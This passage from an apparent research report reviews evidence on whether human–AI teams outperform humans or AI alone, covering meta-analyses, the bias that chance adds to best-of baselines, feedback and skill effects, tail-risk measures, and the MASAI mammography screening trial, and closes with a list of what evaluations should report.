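The kind of task mattered too. Teams did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone when making decisions (g = −0.27), but not when creating something such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second estimate comes from only 34 comparisons, and the true effect could easily be zero.

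### The update for generative AI

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues asked the same questions about generative AI, with almost entirely new experiments:

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Number of comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |
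| Number of comparisons | 370 | 171 |

The confidence interval for the last result (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the earlier one, so it isn't clear that teams have become worse at achieving synergy. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

The two 2026 averages describe different sets of experiments. Researchers who test the AI alone may choose tasks on which it does well, so synergy might be more common in the other 397 experiments. Small experiments also reported larger gains over humans alone than big ones. This can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished, so the figure of 0.53 may be somewhat too high. A standard test for missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues don't consider the result conclusive.

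As in 2024, AI help improved people's performance more when the AI outperformed the human. Teams also did better against both baselines when the human and the AI did separate parts of the task. The evidence is stronger for augmentation (p = 0.005) than for synergy (p = 0.031). The researchers examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two results could appear by chance. Features also tend to occur together. If experiments that divided the work also recruited more skilled participants, for example, the division might not explain the better results.

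AI agents did nearly all the work for this analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and they repeat the process as new studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent from a different company's model family checked another 30. The auditing agent agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about 9% of all papers. The two model families could also misread an unusual experiment in the same way.

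The agents included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably tested models that people no longer use.

### How chance raises the bar

Comparing a team's score with the higher of the human's and the AI's scores is slightly unfair to the team. Each score depends partly on luck. If all three are equally good, the baseline is the score of whichever of the human and the AI was luckier, so the team will look worse on average.

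The size of this bias is easy to calculate if the two scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error, s. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is correct in the long run, so the bias is half the typical gap. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The bias is therefore

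½ × √2 × s × √(2/π) = s/√π ≈ 0.56s.

If s is three percentage points, the team will appear to fall short by 1.7 points on average, even though it is just as good as the human alone and the AI alone. The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap between the human and the AI grows, and is only about 0.05s when the gap is 2s.

This bias probably explains little of the average shortfall. If each score were the mean of 50 people, s would be 0.14 standard deviations and the bias would be at most 0.08 on the scale of g. The bias could produce a shortfall of 0.35 by itself only if each group had fewer than three people.

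The bias could matter more in experiments with few test cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues mention one that used only 15 images. If an AI is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 15 independent cases has a standard error of about ten percentage points. If the team works on the same images, some of the luck affects both scores and cancels out. Researchers can remove the bias by using half the cases to decide which party is better and the other half to compare that party with the team.

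### Do people need more practice?

People may also fall short because experiments give them little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session with 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies gave participants the right answer after each case.

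Synergy averaged 0.12 in conditions with this feedback and −0.17 in those without it, but neither figure clearly differed from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers:

| Conditions with AI explanations | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

One interpretation is that explanations make an AI more persuasive whether or not the AI is right, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so researchers may have given it mainly on tasks that were easy to learn.

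In Fügener and colleagues' 2021 experiment, feedback didn't help people delegate better, which is a reason for caution. But participants saw no explanations, so the experiment didn't test the combination of feedback and explanations, which looks most promising.

### Is some synergy a matter of skill?

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) modelled how much people differ in their ability to work with AI. They used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Their model estimates each person's chance of answering correctly from the question's difficulty and two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

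The ability to work alone and the ability to work with AI were related but distinct. In the group with the most precise estimates, their correlation was 0.64, so one accounted for about 41% of the variation in the other. People whose messages showed more attention to what the AI knew collaborated better with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. A firm that picks its best solo workers to use an AI may therefore overlook some of the people who would use it best.

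Riedl and Weidmann report "synergy" of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. These figures measure the team's gain over the human alone, which this report calls augmentation. The teams also achieved synergy in the stricter sense of outperforming both members. People alone got 55.5% of questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%, so the gains put the teams at roughly 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, which they could hardly have done by copying its answers.

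The same method gave much less favourable results for an earlier experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. Those teams had also done better on average than either the human or the AI alone, but they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing the better of the two answers. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. For one of the three tasks, a set of law-school logic questions, the evidence of synergy no longer held once the model accounted for the chance that other questions would have given different results.

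Conversation may explain the contrast, since a person who can ask an AI to justify a step is more likely to catch a mistake. But the two experiments also used different tasks and different AI systems. Both conversational models date from 2024, and a newer model might answer nearly all of these questions correctly by itself, leaving even a skilled partner little to add.

### The missing experiments on delegation

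The 2024 average says little about delegation, because the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems it covers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the human and the AI in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three:

| Division of work | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the images it expects to classify better than a person would, and passes on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
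| Physical therapists correct the features that an AI uses to assess patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| AI drafts a summary and a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

The average synergy was 0.22, but with so few results the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The image experiment resembles the one by Fügener and colleagues, in which an AI that delegated uncertain images to people also outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. In the summary experiment, the AI wrote the first draft, although people wrote better summaries without it. Dividing the work seems to help when each party gets the part it does better, and can hurt otherwise.

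### When the best average is the wrong choice

Even a perfect estimate of synergy can mislead a risk-averse owner. The travel office's split team, described earlier, averaged less than the volatile AI alone, but the office's risk-averse head still valued the team more than either the humans or the AI alone.

A meta-analysis of average scores would classify this team as failing to achieve synergy. To see its advantage, an evaluator has to measure the spread of results as well as the average. Variance is one measure of spread, but it treats unusually good months the same as unusually bad ones, and it can fail to reveal rare disasters.

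A measure that concentrates on bad results is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which finance researchers call expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts all the outcomes from worst to best, takes the first twentieth and averages them. Suppose an agent and a team each make 1,000 bookings. The agent makes five errors that cost 4,000 each, and the team makes 150 errors that cost 160 each:

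| | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings with an error | 0.5% | 15% |
| Average loss per booking | 20 | 24 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of bookings | 400 | 160 |

The AI makes far fewer errors and has the lower average loss, but its bad bookings are much more expensive. An owner who fears large losses might reasonably choose the team. "Value at risk" would not show her this danger, because it measures only the loss at the edge of the worst 5%. For the AI, that loss is zero, because 99.5% of its bookings go well.

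The evaluator also has to decide whose outcomes to sort. A traveller cares about her own trip, so the worst 5% of bookings is a sensible measure for her. A travel office that pays for every error may care more about its worst months, which depend on whether errors cluster.

Short trials can easily miss rare losses. If the AI makes an expensive error in one booking out of 200, an evaluator needs about 600 bookings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. Deliberately testing difficult cases takes fewer bookings, provided the evaluator accounts for how rarely those cases occur in practice.

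Vaccaro and colleagues recommend scores that include the expected cost of each type of error. They point out that keeping a human involved may be worthwhile even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, because the human may prevent some rare but very costly errors.

### Breast screening with and without AI

Breast cancer screening shows why the type of error matters. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*,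 one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, since the confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference was 82 cancers against 93, which could easily be due to chance.

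The evidence that AI support found more cancers during screening is stronger. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women who get a normal result, was 98.5% in both groups.

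AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If these estimates are right, most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have done harm, which would make them overdiagnoses. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so the rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients.

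Overall accuracy would be a terrible way to score this trial. Hardly any of the women had cancer, so a program that declared everyone healthy would be right more often than the radiologists. The last column below counts a missed cancer as 20 times as bad as a false alarm:

| Per 1,000 women | Missed cancers | False alarms | Correct results | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading | 1.55 | 14.9 | 98.4% | 46 |
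| Two radiologists | 1.76 | 14.9 | 98.3% | 50 |
| Declaring everyone healthy | 7.95 | 0 | 99.2% | 159 |

The weight of 20 is a judgement, but screening practice gives some idea of a reasonable range. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) used 40,829 readings by Dutch radiologists to estimate the effect of each radiologist flagging more or fewer women. Flagging ten more per 1,000 would find 0.29 more cancers, with about 33 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Flagging ten fewer would miss 0.65 more cancers and avoid about 14 false alarms for each one missed. The current threshold is therefore sensible if missing a cancer is between about 14 and 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

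Women seem willing to accept many false alarms. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a survey of 1,018 women in which over 60% would accept a 20% chance of a false alarm for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is almost seven false alarms per cancer detected, and some women might have accepted more.

Net-benefit measures include a weight for how much worse one type of error is than the other. The area under the curve, a more common score, is the chance that a test rates a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy woman. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* points out that this score can't reflect how much worse one type of error is. Averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases would also add nothing here. Fewer than 2% of women in either group had a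 missed cancer or a false alarm, so the worst 5% includes every error and ranks the groups in the same order as the average loss across all women.

In MASAI the two groups had the same rate of false alarms, so the choice of weight hardly affects the comparison between them. The weight would matter a great deal in a comparison with the AI alone, but the trial did not include one. MASAI therefore can't show synergy, since we don't know whether the AI alone would have found more cancers or raised more false alarms than the team.

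### Can other studies supply the missing baseline?

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a different AI alone on the stored mammograms of 115,973 British women. It detected 54.1% of cancers, while the first radiologist or other trained reader detected 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. Sensitivity looks much lower than in MASAI mainly because Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round.

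They then simulated a team by replacing the second human reader with the AI. This team detected 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 8.6 for two human readers and 9.33 for the AI alone. It found 231 cancers that the human pairs had missed, but missed 40 that the pairs had found. The result may indicate synergy, but detecting more cancers isn't enough if false alarms also rise. In practice, readers might also behave differently if they knew their partner was an AI.

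These results can't fill the gap in MASAI, because AI systems perform very differently from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an average area under the curve of 0.89 for AI alone, with an expected range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new study. Even the same system's performance can change. When Kelly and colleagues ran their system alongside normal screening at two services, without letting it affect any woman's care, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold on mammograms from years earlier and had to reset it after about two weeks.

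Running an AI silently like this is a safe way to measure the AI-alone baseline when nobody would let the AI decide. But women whom only the AI flags don't get further tests. If one of them has a cancer that no doctor diagnoses during the follow-up period, the AI's correct warning counts as a false alarm.

### What a sound evaluation should report

Vaccaro and colleagues call for shared benchmark tasks, standard ways of describing how people and AI work together, and a public store of raw data. For a team that has to choose who acts, a useful report would include:

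- results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases, or an explanation of why one is missing
- the number of cases that both got right, only the human got right, only the AI got right and neither got right, which shows how much delegation could achieve
- who made the final decision, what they saw before making it, and how often they delegated
- the cost of each type of error, chosen before anyone sees the results and preferably by the people who will bear it
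- the average loss and the average of the worst outcomes, with the number of cases behind each
- the uncertainty in every score, including uncertainty about which party is better alone
- the time and money that each arrangement used, since a team that matches the AI but takes an hour longer is a worse choice
- how much practice and feedback people had, and whether they were still improving at the end
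- the version and settings of the AI, and the date of the test.

The evaluator should publish the results case by case where privacy allows. A risk-neutral firm and a risk-averse one could then apply their own weights to the same data and might reasonably choose different teams.
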